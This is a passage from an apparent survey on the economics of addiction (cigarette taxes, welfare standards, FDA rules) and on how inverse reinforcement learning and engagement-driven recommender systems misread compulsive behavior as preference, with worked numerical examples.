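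The zeros in the table are based on the assumption that money is worth the same to everyone. But in states 2 and 3, the tax moves money from people who have just lapsed to those who haven't. People who have lapsed have also just paid for the drug, so they may need the money more. A subsidy would move money the other way and insure people against the cost of a lapse. Bernheim and Rangel find that subsidizing a drug can therefore be better than neither taxing nor subsidizing it, even when people use too much of it.

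Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, apply the same reasoning to treatment for poor addicts, clean needles and the Swiss policy of supplying heroin cheaply to severe addicts. These measures limit the damage from use that people can't fully control, but may also encourage experimentation by making addiction less frightening. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the best tax on an addictive good may be well below the harm it does to others.

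In the 2002 analysis, criminalization has an advantage over taxation because it makes a drug scarce. People who plan to use the drug can arrange a supply in advance, while people in the hot mode want it at once and may not find it. But they may also put themselves in danger while searching. The analysis leaves out the costs of enforcement, corruption and black markets, so it isn't enough to justify a ban.

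Bernheim and Rangel's alternative is something closer to a license, under which licensed sellers would supply the drug at cost but people could give up their right to buy it in any future period. In the model, this gives everyone the best possible outcome, because people would block exactly the purchases they don't want. Filling prescriptions only on the following day would work similarly, and some American states already let problem gamblers ban themselves from casinos.

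All these results are weaker if people in the hot mode respond to prices at all. Bernheim and Rangel expect a small tax to help if that response is large enough. The success of vouchers and prizes in treatment suggests that the strict model probably understates how much taxes can help.

### Who gains and who pays

Cigarette taxes take a larger share of income from the poor. In 1997–98, according to Gruber and Koszegi, American households in the bottom quarter by income spent an average of 3.2 percent of their income on cigarettes, compared with 0.4 percent in the top quarter. When they compare households by total spending or education, which reflect lifetime income better, the gap shrinks from eightfold to about fourfold.

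But a present-biased smoker who cuts down because of a tax also gains from smoking less. Suppose a pack costs $5 and does $5 of harm that the smoker doesn't take into account. If a small tax increase costs a group of smokers $1 in extra payments, they gain $1 times their price elasticity (ignoring its minus sign) from smoking less. They come out 10 cents ahead if their elasticity is 1.1 and lose 70 cents if it is 0.3. Gruber and Koszegi report that poorer smokers respond much more to prices, and they estimate that cigarette taxes are progressive for most plausible parameter values.

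The conclusion depends on why poorer people smoke more. If they have a lower β, they gain more from a tax. If they have a lower δ, or if smoking shortens their lives by less, the uncounted harm is smaller and the tax is more regressive. Even if the group gains on average, the poorest smokers who don't cut down lose a lot, because they pay the whole tax and get no health benefit.

The best tax on e-cigarettes also depends on whether people who vape less smoke more. Suppose each unit of vaping does $1 of uncounted harm, each pack of cigarettes does $2 of uncounted harm beyond what its tax covers, and each unit of vaping that a tax prevents leads to 0.3 extra packs. The best tax on vaping is then $1 − 0.3 × $2 = 40 cents per unit. If each prevented unit led to 0.6 extra packs, the best policy would be a subsidy of 20 cents per unit. The recent finding that higher prices didn't significantly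 increase smoking among 700 adult vapers supports a tax, but a study of that size could miss a moderate effect.

### Whose judgment should count

Gruber and Köszegi's tax relies on long-run preferences. One argument for this standard is that people would vote by these preferences on a tax that starts tomorrow. Bernheim and Rangel add that if an observer combines the preferences of all a person's selves, and no single self has much weight, the result over a long life will be close to long-run preferences. For example, when a choice trades comfort on day 100 for health on day 101, the person weighs those two days using δ alone on each of the first 99 days, and β enters only on day 100.

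The same reasoning favors the cold mode if hot states are brief, even when choices made in them have lasting effects. This is a good reason not to base the welfare standard only on what a person wants in one moment. But skeptics object that a choice made during a craving also reveals a preference.

Another standard approves a policy only if it makes every self better off, so nobody has to choose between the selves. Gruber and Köszegi show that a small tax meets this standard in their model. Each self was already smoking the amount it thought best, so smoking slightly less does it almost no harm, and it benefits because later selves also smoke less.

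Larger interventions rarely meet this standard. For the smoker with a β of 0.7, forced abstinence tomorrow is worth +1.4 to today's self and −1.6 to tomorrow's, so the standard doesn't settle whether to impose it. Permanent abstinence comes much closer. Each self loses 1.6 units on its own day but gains 1.4 for every later day, so every self gains except those on the last two days of life. Those two exceptions are enough for it to fail. The standard therefore supports some tax but can't determine how high it should be.

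In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a criterion based on what people choose in different circumstances. Option A is better than option B if the person never picks B when A is available. This avoids any claim about hidden "true" preferences. But the smoker in the example chooses today to abstain tomorrow, then chooses to smoke when tomorrow comes, so the criterion can't rank the two options. If abstaining causes 10 units of discomfort and β is 0.7, the criterion ranks abstaining higher only if the later benefit is above 14.3, and smoking higher only if the benefit is below 10. Most disputes about self-control fall between those limits.

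Analysts can narrow the gap by setting aside choices that other evidence shows to be mistakes. For Bernheim and Rangel, these would include substance use caused by the brain's faulty forecast of pleasure. The criterion then depends on how good that evidence is, and the earlier doubts about wanting and liking apply here too.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer refuse to separate welfare from choice. They argue that there is no objective standard of self-interest by which economists could call a choice a mistake, and their temptation model explains commitment devices without calling any choice one. This position has a strong logical basis, since some set of preferences can explain any pattern of choices. It also protects people from officials who claim to know their real interests. Bernheim and Rangel take that danger seriously, noting that psychiatrists long classified homosexuality as a disorder.

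They reply that some choices are plainly mistakes. American visitors to London are sometimes hit by cars because they look left before stepping into the road, even though they know traffic comes from the right. Taken literally, revealed preference implies that they preferred looking left to being safe, yet any of them would have been grateful to be pulled back from the curb.

This example refutes the strongest form of Gul and Pesendorfer's position, but it doesn't settle the case of smokers, who often know the danger perfectly well and may resent being stopped.

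### Do taxes make smokers happier?

Researchers can use self-reported happiness to test how taxes affect welfare without inferring welfare from choices. Consistent smokers should be worse off after a tax increase, while present-biased smokers could be better off. Gruber and Koszegi describe a study in which Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan matched cigarette taxes to answers from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Higher taxes were associated with greater reported well-being among smokers but not among other people.

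Comparing smokers before and after a tax increase would be misleading, because the unhappiest smokers might be the ones who quit. Gruber and Mullainathan therefore compared people whose characteristics made them likely to smoke with people who were unlikely to. This also helps rule out the possibility that people in high-tax states were simply becoming happier. But something else could have changed at the same time for people likely to smoke.

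The result is evidence against the view that taxes only hurt smokers. It is weaker evidence for present bias in particular, because a tax could also help smokers who mispredict their cravings or whose response to cues depends partly on price. Defenders of revealed preference can also object that happiness is only one of the things people want.

### Subtracting lost enjoyment

American regulators have had to quantify this disagreement. When people quit because of a tobacco rule, they gain health but lose whatever they enjoyed about smoking. In its analysis of a rule proposed in 2014, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reduced the estimated health benefits by 70 percent to allow for lost enjoyment. It had earlier used 50 percent for graphic warnings on cigarette packs. A group of economists that included Chaloupka and Gruber objected that almost none of the lost enjoyment should count,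 pointing out that most smokers start young and later want to quit. *Behavioral Welfare Economics and FDA Tobacco Regulations* treats the problem as one that calls for the kind of welfare analysis Bernheim and Rangel propose.

The earlier example of a smoker whose discomfort varies from day to day shows how the right deduction depends on the model. Abstaining always brings 12 units of later benefit, and the discomfort of abstaining is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. Suppose a rule gets people to abstain on the days when they would otherwise smoke against their long-run interests.

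| Smoker | Days the rule affects | Average discomfort | Share of the health gain to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased, β = 0.7 | discomfort between 8.4 and 12 | 10.2 | 85% |
| Cue-triggered | hot-mode days with discomfort below 12 | 6 | 50% |

A consistent smoker has no such days, because they smoke only when the discomfort of abstaining is above 12. A rule that stopped them would reduce their enjoyment by more than it improved their health.

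A large deduction is therefore compatible with present bias. The economists' objection is stronger if much of the discomfort comes from withdrawal, which fades after people quit, or if people would never have acquired the habit if they had foreseen it. Chaloupka and colleagues' estimate that smoking costs smokers about $400 a week also depends on judging them by less addicted preferences.

Regulators can't infer smokers' lost enjoyment directly from what they pay. Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, points out that the price people will pay for a habit-forming ingredient reflects its later effects as well as its immediate value. Suppose a smoker gets $11 of enjoyment from a pack and expects it to do $3 of later harm. The smoker will pay only $8, so an analyst who treats that $8 as the enjoyment will underestimate how much of it the smoker loses by quitting. If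 smoking now makes later cigarettes more enjoyable, the analyst can overestimate the loss instead.

Auer tests for such effects in records of purchases of cereal, whose sugar and salt might be habit-forming. Allowing for habits made some households' choices look more coherent. However, the test assumes that each household discounts the future consistently. It can show that a price reflects expected later effects, but not whether people gave those effects enough weight.

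## Choosing an observation model for compulsive behavior

Like the regulators, a program that learns a person's values from behavior has to estimate how much smoking reflects enjoyment and how much reflects something else, but it does so for a single smoker. Computer scientists call this kind of learning *inverse reinforcement learning*. The program observes behavior and infers a reward function, the counterpart of an economist's utility function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program starts with the reward function and searches for behavior that earns a high reward.

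### From choices to values

The program needs a *likelihood*, which is the probability that a person with given values would make the observed choices. Most programs use the logit rule, also known as the Boltzmann rule:

P(smoke) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αU))

Here U is the utility of smoking minus the utility of abstaining, and α is how reliably the person picks the better option. They pick each option half the time when α is 0, and almost always pick the better one when α is very large. Behavior depends only on the product αU, so the examples below set α to 1.

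Suppose a person smokes on eight days out of ten. If U is 0, the probability of that sequence of choices is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If U is 1.39, the chance of smoking is 80 percent each day, and the probability of the sequence is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.007. The data are therefore about seven times as likely under the higher value. A Bayesian program multiplies these likelihoods by its prior probabilities for U. With enough data, its estimate converges on the value that reproduces the observed rate. If the person smokes on a share p of days, that value is U = ln(p/(1 − p)).

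### One smoker, three sets of values

Now suppose that a person smokes on 80 percent of days when cigarettes are in sight and on 20 percent of other days.

An observer who assumes consistent choice applies the formula directly and infers that smoking is worth ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39 to the person when cigarettes are in sight and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 when they are not.

An observer who assumes cue-triggered mistakes infers the person's values from the days without cigarettes in sight, and so concludes that smoking is worth −1.39 on every day. In this model, a visible pack sometimes triggers a hot mode, in which the person always smokes. If h is the chance that it does, then h + (1 − h) × 0.2 = 0.8, so h is 0.75.

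If an observer assumes present bias, with a β of 0.6 and a future harm of 4 units per cigarette, they model the person as acting on the pleasure of smoking minus 0.6 × 4. For this to equal 1.39 when cigarettes are in sight, the pleasure must be 3.79. Smoking is then worth 3.79 − 4 = −0.21 by the person's long-run preferences, which count the harm in full.

| Observation model | Value of smoking, cigarettes in sight | Value of smoking, other days | Why the person smokes more when cigarettes are in sight |
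|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent choice | +1.39 | −1.39 | smoking is worth more |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | −1.39 | −1.39 | hot mode on 75% of these days |
| Present bias | −0.21 | −2.99 | pleasure is 3.79 instead of 1.01 |

All three models reproduce both percentages exactly, so observing more days of the same kind can't help choose between them. After 100 days with cigarettes in sight, the estimate of +1.39 has a standard error of 0.25. After 10,000 days, the standard error is 0.025, but the true value could still be −1.39.

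The present-biased model's result also depends heavily on β. With a β of 0.7, the long-run value is +0.19. In the field experiment that paid smokers to abstain, the confidence interval for β was 0.54 to 0.73. Over that interval, the long-run value ranges from −0.45 to +0.31, so even a careful estimate of β may not settle whether this person's smoking is worthwhile.

### Why more of the same data does not help

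Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the person's values into actions and includes all their biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. Observing the person in more situations does not necessarily help, because some planner would also produce those choices.

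Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the smoker wants nothing and follows a fixed pattern of behavior. In another, the smoker wants to do exactly what they do at every moment. In a third, they want the opposite and always fail. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also turns any sensible explanation into an equally simple one with the opposite values.

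These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one can design a language in which any chosen explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. They conclude that a program needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that it can't learn these from observation alone. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Limiting the choice to three economic models is already a strong normative assumption, but it still doesn't determine whether the smoker places positive or negative value on smoking.

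Choices also reveal only differences in utility. A smoker with a net value of +1.39 might get 1.39 from smoking and 0 from abstaining, or −10.61 from smoking and −12 from abstaining. In the second case, the smoker is severely addicted and would be much better off if they had never started. Researchers usually set the utility of one option to zero. Abbring and colleagues note that this assumption is substantive but can't be rejected with choice data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a related result, that the reward is identified exactly if some known pattern of behavior earns zero expected reward in every situation. Abstinence is the natural candidate for a smoker, but a poor one because withdrawal can make its reward negative.

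### When the observation model is wrong

A wrong reward function does little harm if a program only has to imitate someone. Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that accuracy is crucial when the aim is to learn what the person wants.

Some errors in the observation model matter much more than others. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate report that assuming the wrong level of noise in the Boltzmann rule only rescales the inferred reward, which is harmless. But they prove that assuming even a slightly wrong discount factor can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one.

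Large rewards and penalties can cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose each cigarette gives a person a reward of 9,500 units today and a penalty of 10,000 tomorrow. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, these cancel exactly and don't affect the person's behavior. With a δ of 0.96, each cigarette is a net loss of 100 units. Few people have values like these, so this is a worst case. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't among them.

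They also prove that a small error in the observed behavior can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Hot modes make this especially likely. When the hot mode has a 75 percent chance of occurring, lowering the value of smoking from −1.39 to −3 reduces the chance of smoking only from 80 to 76 percent. An observer who knew about the hot mode but slightly mismeasured how often the person smoked would badly misjudge how much the person disliked smoking.

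Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also construct small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors, but they consider these cases contrived. They prove that if the logarithm of each choice's probability always curves downward as the reward parameters change, the expected squared error in those parameters is at most proportional to the error in the human model. In their experiments with simulated biases and with people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

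This result is encouraging for ordinary imperfections in decision-making, but it doesn't apply to the cue-triggered smoker. The logarithm of that smoker's chance of smoking curves upward over part of the range, because most of their smoking when cigarettes are in sight doesn't depend on their values.

*Human irrationality* (2021) finds in simulations that inference suffers far more from wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule than from the irrationality itself. In one example, a shortsighted person walks to a small reward because they can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule concludes that the two rewards must be worth about the same.

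### Knowing the bias is not enough

Even the right model of a present-biased person may leave their long-run preferences unknown. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies naive people, sophisticated people, and *resolute* people, who always carry out their original plan. In its example, joining a gym gives a reward of −1 now, and exercising gives −16 in the next period and +30 one period later. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. The resolute person joins and exercises, the naive one joins but doesn't exercise, and the sophisticated one never joins.

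Skalse and Abate prove that we generally can't infer from behavior what any of these people would choose under a different form of discounting, even with unlimited data and a correct model. The result holds in nearly all environments of limited length. A program has to make this kind of inference to learn a person's long-run preferences.

In the smoking example, an observer who knows that β is 0.6 can infer from behavior only that the pleasure minus 0.6 times the future harm is 1.39. The long-run value is then 1.39 minus 0.4 times the harm. If the harm is 4, smoking is a small mistake (−0.21), but if it is 2, smoking is worthwhile (+0.59). The observer had to get the figure of 4 from other sources, such as medical evidence and a judgment about how much this person cares about their health.

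### Recent attempts to model people better

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses an observation model in which the number of steps people plan ahead varies with their situation. The method correctly predicted 64.7 percent of actions in a street-crossing game and 71.8 percent in a driving game, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 percent for a standard method. But the rewards it inferred were consistent with those from the standard method, so a more realistic observation model can improve predictions of what people do without changing the estimate of what they value.

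*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models biases in attention. This approach could suit the version of Bernheim and Rangel's theory in which a cue makes a person overlook options or consequences.

Other recent results allow for imperfect choices only within limits. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when a person is slightly mistaken about their goal, the reward a program learns works about as well in new settings as the person's own behavior would. This guarantee is useful when the person is an expert, but a program that did as well as a relapsing smoker would repeat the relapses. The proof also assumes that a reward close to the true one explains the person's behavior in every setting. This assumption fails in the cue-triggered example, where the reward that explains the behavior has the wrong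 sign.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning to choose well. It proves that some methods can recover such people's preferences in certain settings and that no method can in others. The approach might suit a new smoker who is discovering the risks, but it assumes that choices improve over time, and a smoker's choices may not improve even after thirty years.

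*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the decision model is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own. The observer can't tell from the calculation that +1.39 was inferred using the wrong model.

### Data that can separate the explanations

When more data of the same kind doesn't help, a different kind can. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty can reveal people's exact preferences even when they choose imperfectly. The proof covers separate decisions, but a decision to smoke one cigarette affects the decision about the next.

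For compulsive behavior, five kinds of data are useful. The table lists them roughly from most to least informative about a person's values:

| Data | What they can separate | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Costly commitments | people who foresee unwanted use from consistent and fully naive people | present bias, temptation or cue-triggered mistakes |
| Random variation in cues | use that depends on a cue from use that doesn't | mistakes or changes of taste |
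| Predictions compared with behavior | people who misjudge their future use from those who don't | which mistake they are making |
| Cue avoidance | people who expect cues to affect them from those who don't | mistakes or changes of taste |
| Stated regret | mistakes that people recognize during use from present bias | almost everything, if the regret comes afterwards |

Commitments come first because they can show how much someone values not using. In the example, suppose the randomness in the person's choices is error. Making cigarettes unavailable on a day when they would have been in sight is then worth 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11 units to the cue-triggered smoker and 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.17 to the present-biased one. The consistent smoker would lose 1.11. How much people will pay for a commitment could therefore help distinguish the three types of smoker, provided they understand their own problem.

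The type of commitment matters too. Bernheim and Rangel describe methadone, which produces a mild high, and naltrexone, which reduces the high from opioids. A consistent heroin user might take methadone as a substitute, but would have little reason to take naltrexone unless it also reduced craving. Commitments can mislead an observer when people accept them by mistake or to please someone. Many of the gym members who signed contracts to exercise less probably did so for one of these reasons. An observer also learns little when someone refuses a commitment, because naive people refuse them as well.

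Cues are informative only if something other than the person's plans determines when they appear. A smoker may put a pack on the table because they already intend to smoke. If an experimenter hid the pack on random days and the person still smoked on 80 percent of them, seeing the pack was not the cause. If smoking fell to 20 percent on those days, seeing the pack was the cause, but it could have changed the person's tastes instead of causing a mistake.

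Natural changes in cues are harder to interpret. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that addicted Vietnam veterans relapsed much less than other young male addicts because they met fewer familiar cues at home, but coming home also ended the stress of war.

Comparing predictions with behavior is most informative about people who don't understand their own problem. On days with cigarettes in sight, the consistent smoker correctly predicts that they will smoke 80 percent of the time. A fully naive present-biased smoker expects to act on the long-run value of −0.21 and so predicts 45 percent. Someone unaware of their hot modes predicts 20 percent. But people who know their weakness also predict 80 percent, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that a person is content. A wrong forecast could also come from projection bias or wishful thinking.

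Evans and colleagues illustrate avoidance with an imaginary person who chooses where to eat three times. The person goes to a donut shop twice, but once takes a long detour around one to reach a vegetarian cafe. Evans and colleagues' program, which allows for temptation, gives a 59 percent probability that the person prefers the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54 percent agreed. A program that assumes consistent choice infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise.

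The detour can mislead, though, because the person might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Treatment programs also advise recovering addicts to stay away from places where they used drugs, so some of those who avoid them may just be following that advice.

Reports of regret are easier to collect than other evidence, but also harder to interpret. Even a smoker whose preferences are consistent over time may wish that past smoking had done no harm. Regret during use is more informative because present bias can't explain it, but people may also express regret because they think others expect it.

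### Mistaking enjoyment for compulsion

An observer can also make the opposite error and mistake something a person values for a compulsion. Suppose the cigarettes are in sight because friends have come over, and the person enjoys smoking with them. Smoking is then worth +1.39 on those days. An observer who assumes cue-triggered mistakes would infer a value of −1.39 and might try to stop the person from smoking. If the observer succeeded, the person would lose 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11 units on each of those days, the same amount the cue-triggered smoker loses if nobody helps.

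A good check is to apply the model to something that nobody considers compulsive, as "An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction" did with milk. Suppose someone plays the guitar on 80 percent of days when it is on its stand and 20 percent of days when it is in its case. The cue-mistake calculation implies that this person dislikes playing and enters a hot mode on three-quarters of the days when they see the guitar. It is far more likely that seeing the guitar reminds them of something they enjoy, or that they leave it out when they plan to play. Doing something more often when a cue is visible is therefore not enough to show compulsion.

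Harm alone doesn't make a choice a mistake, so a designer shouldn't try to avoid this result by applying the cue-mistake model only to harmful activities. The program would then treat risky pleasures as compulsions whenever its designer disapproved of them. Evidence from the person is a better guide to which choices are mistakes. The guitarist would probably refuse to pay to have the guitar locked away, accurately predict how much they would play, and rarely regret playing. If a smoker showed the same pattern and understood the risks, an observer should take the pleasure seriously, though people can be wrong about what they would enjoy without the habit.

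### Averaging, asking and caution

A program that can't identify the right model can average over several. If it gives the three models equal weight, the value of smoking with cigarettes in sight averages −0.07. If it gives half the weight to consistent choice and a quarter to each of the others, the average is +0.29. Since all three models fit the data equally well, the data never change the weights, so the initial weights determine whether the program encourages or discourages smoking.

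Averaging becomes more useful when the program has data that distinguish the models. Suppose the chance of accepting a costly commitment is 2 percent for a consistent smoker, 10 percent for a present-biased one and 30 percent for a cue-triggered one. If the program starts with equal weights on the three models, an acceptance would change the average value from −0.07 to about −1, and a refusal would change it only to +0.08.

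The program can also ask the person. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that understanding preferences requires introspection and discussion as well as observed choices. Behavior is a poor guide to *second-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies Sen's argument to these desires.

But answers can also mislead. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people whose ratings companies use to train language models often answer without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot. For 18.6 percent of prompts in one dataset, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions over time and varying their wording and order.

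These checks would help with a smoker, but someone who gives one answer during a craving and another after a cigarette may have real preferences that change with their state. A program should record that state rather than discard the answers as noise. Consistent answers can also be misunderstood, since "I want to quit" need not mean that a person wants to stop now. Asking what they would like to happen the next time they see a pack of cigarettes is more informative.

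Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that no policy is safe against every possible set of values, so even a cautious program can do harm. Whatever a program does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. In the example, the consistent smoker loses 1.11 units a day if the program blocks the cigarettes, and the cue-triggered smoker loses the same amount if it does nothing.

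Small, reversible steps are a better form of caution. Suppose a program suggests keeping the pack in a drawer, which takes 0.2 units of effort to open. The cue-triggered smoker then smokes on 20 percent of those days instead of 80, and gains 0.6 × 1.39 = 0.83 units a day. Someone who wants to smoke on those days whether or not the pack is visible loses at most 0.2. The drawer is worthwhile on average if the chance that the person is cue-triggered is above about one in five.

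But if seeing the pack is part of what makes smoking enjoyable, hiding it could leave a consistent smoker worse off by up to 1.39 units a day. The program should therefore suggest the drawer, preferably when the person isn't craving a cigarette, and let them take the pack out again.

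## Recommender systems that learn from habitual use

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or songs to show people, usually by predicting what they will do with them. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Designers of such systems predict clicks but hope to identify preferences, according to *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023). They assume that people choose consistently, so if someone watches a video for longer, it must be worth more to them.

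### One more video

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this assumption can mislead even a platform that only wants its users to be happy. The paper models each user as having two decision-making systems. The deliberate *system 2* decides whether to open the app and, when it has control, whether to leave. The impulsive *system 1* responds to each item, and if it likes one, the user goes on to the next without considering whether to stop.

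Suppose each video is worth v to system 2 while its interest lasts, and takes up time worth W elsewhere. After each video, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once its interest has ended, system 1 keeps the user watching with probability p per video, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*. On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) videos and then watches p/(1 − p) more, so:

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

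Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 foresees all this and stays away if the welfare from a visit would be negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five videos and gains 1 unit from each. The results then depend on moreishness:

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (a visit would last 14) | 0 (a visit would bring −4) |

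As a platform tries increasingly moreish videos, sessions grow from five videos to nine while the user's welfare falls by four-fifths. Then the user suddenly quits. Becker and Murphy's model also produces abrupt quitting, but it depends on the addictive stock. In this model, past use has no effect on later enjoyment.

The platform could also lengthen sessions to nine videos by making the videos interesting for longer. If q rises to 8/9 and p is 0, the user wants all nine and gains 9 units. Session length alone isn't enough to distinguish this case from the one in which the user gains 1 unit.

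Moreishness isn't always bad, either. If a video's value v rises with its moreishness p, as in v = 2 + 0.8p, then raising p from 0 to 0.5 increases welfare from 5 to 6, and raising it further reduces welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the two kinds of content to potato chips and salad. A host who sees an empty bowl should refill the salad, but perhaps not the chips.

They suggest several ways for a platform to tell which kind it is serving. It can survey users after their sessions, since in the model satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater. The platform can also check whether longer sessions come with fewer visits, or insert suggested breaks. A break should matter little to someone who still wants to watch, but gives someone who is merely hooked a chance to leave. These tests still require the designer to assume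 how a break or autoplay affects people, which usage data alone can't show.

### Training the feed

Users can try to correct a recommender system by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead they must look for this to be worthwhile. In its model, the algorithm maximizes engagement, while the user's system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and system 1 determines for how long.

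One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 units per recommendation and the singer 9, but the singer holds the person's attention twice as long. Suppose also that most other users want the singer, so the algorithm plays the singer by default.

Refusing the singer costs 9 units now and brings 10 units instead of 9 from each later recommendation. If the person discounts each recommendation by a factor γ relative to the one before, refusing is worthwhile when 10γ > 9. Shirali expresses this as a minimum planning horizon:

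1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)) = 10/(10 − 9) = 10 recommendations

Here r(b) is the value of the better item and r(a) is the value of the tempting one. People with a shorter horizon accept the singer every time, so their choices look the same as those of fans who want nothing else. If the singer were worth only 5 units, a horizon of just over two recommendations would be enough. Users therefore need the longest horizon when each bad recommendation harms them least, although small losses can add up over years.

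The users in Shirali's model discount exponentially. If this person were also present-biased, with a β of 0.7, the required horizon would rise to about 14 recommendations, and a naive person might keep planning to start refusing tomorrow.

A button that signals disinterest makes it easier to train the algorithm. Suppose pressing it takes half a unit of effort. The person can then press it and still listen to the singer almost half the time, because below that rate the singer brings the algorithm less listening than calm music would. Training the algorithm now yields about 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 = 4 units immediately instead of none, and the required horizon falls from 10 recommendations to 6. The button helps less against more absorbing content. If the singer held the person's attention ten times as long as calm music, the horizon would fall only to 9.6.

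These results assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Real users may not know whether skipping a video has any effect.

### Addiction or a free evening

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, look for addiction directly in viewing records. They treat watch time earlier in a session as the addictive stock, T, and start a new session after a gap of more than an hour. They then fit this equation:

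utility = aC − ½bC² + wCT

C is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video (plus one), and w measures reinforcement. w was positive in two datasets, one covering 10,000 volunteers and about a million views. Xu and colleagues conclude that users show addictive behavior, with an "addiction phase" averaging 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 in the other.

The data don't support that conclusion, partly because "utility" here is the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video watched. Watch time therefore appears on both sides of the equation, which includes no separate measure of whether people were glad they had watched.

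Ordinary persistence could also produce a positive w, the same problem that made milk look addictive. Suppose someone finishes 80 percent of videos on free evenings and 20 percent on busy ones, and that finishing one video has no effect on the next. Over equal numbers of free and busy evenings, this person finishes 68 percent of the videos that follow a finished one and 32 percent of those that follow an unfinished one. The difference comes entirely from the kind of evening, even though watching seems to cause more watching.

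The stock also barely accumulates. Xu and colleagues set its fading rate at 90 percent per video, so under the usual rule for the stock, T would mostly reflect the previous video. The formula they print, however, gives the most weight to the first video of the session. Even if w measured true reinforcement, Becker and Murphy require reinforcement to outweigh the growing harm from past use, and this equation has no term for harm.

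Xu and colleagues offer two supporting comparisons. They found almost no addictive pattern on a shopping site, but those records cover ads shown and clicked rather than time spent watching. They also cite a study in which students watched videos for an average of 5.63 minutes, but the videos were lectures. If anything, that similarity suggests the method might classify studying as addiction.

They also trained a language model to simulate viewers, using the same equation as its reward. When they gave the simulated viewers more varied videos, the addiction phase shrank to about 2.3 minutes. This may mean that variety breaks a habit, or just that people watch less when they see videos they like less. A better test would be to interrupt real sessions at random and check whether people watched less afterward.

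### Automatic clicks and stated preferences

Some choices may be a better guide to a person's values than others. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) argues that algorithms learn more bias from quick, automatic choices than from deliberate ones. In the first experiment, 981 people chose movies recommended by strangers, whose names the researchers had assigned at random. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender's name suggested someone of their own group, defined by race and gender. Among people rushed by a countdown, the difference was 3.1 points.

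Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on each set of choices. The one trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about one place for the other. A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a similar difference in rankings. But the men's own choices showed no significant favoritism in either condition, so this experiment is weaker evidence that rushing causes the bias.

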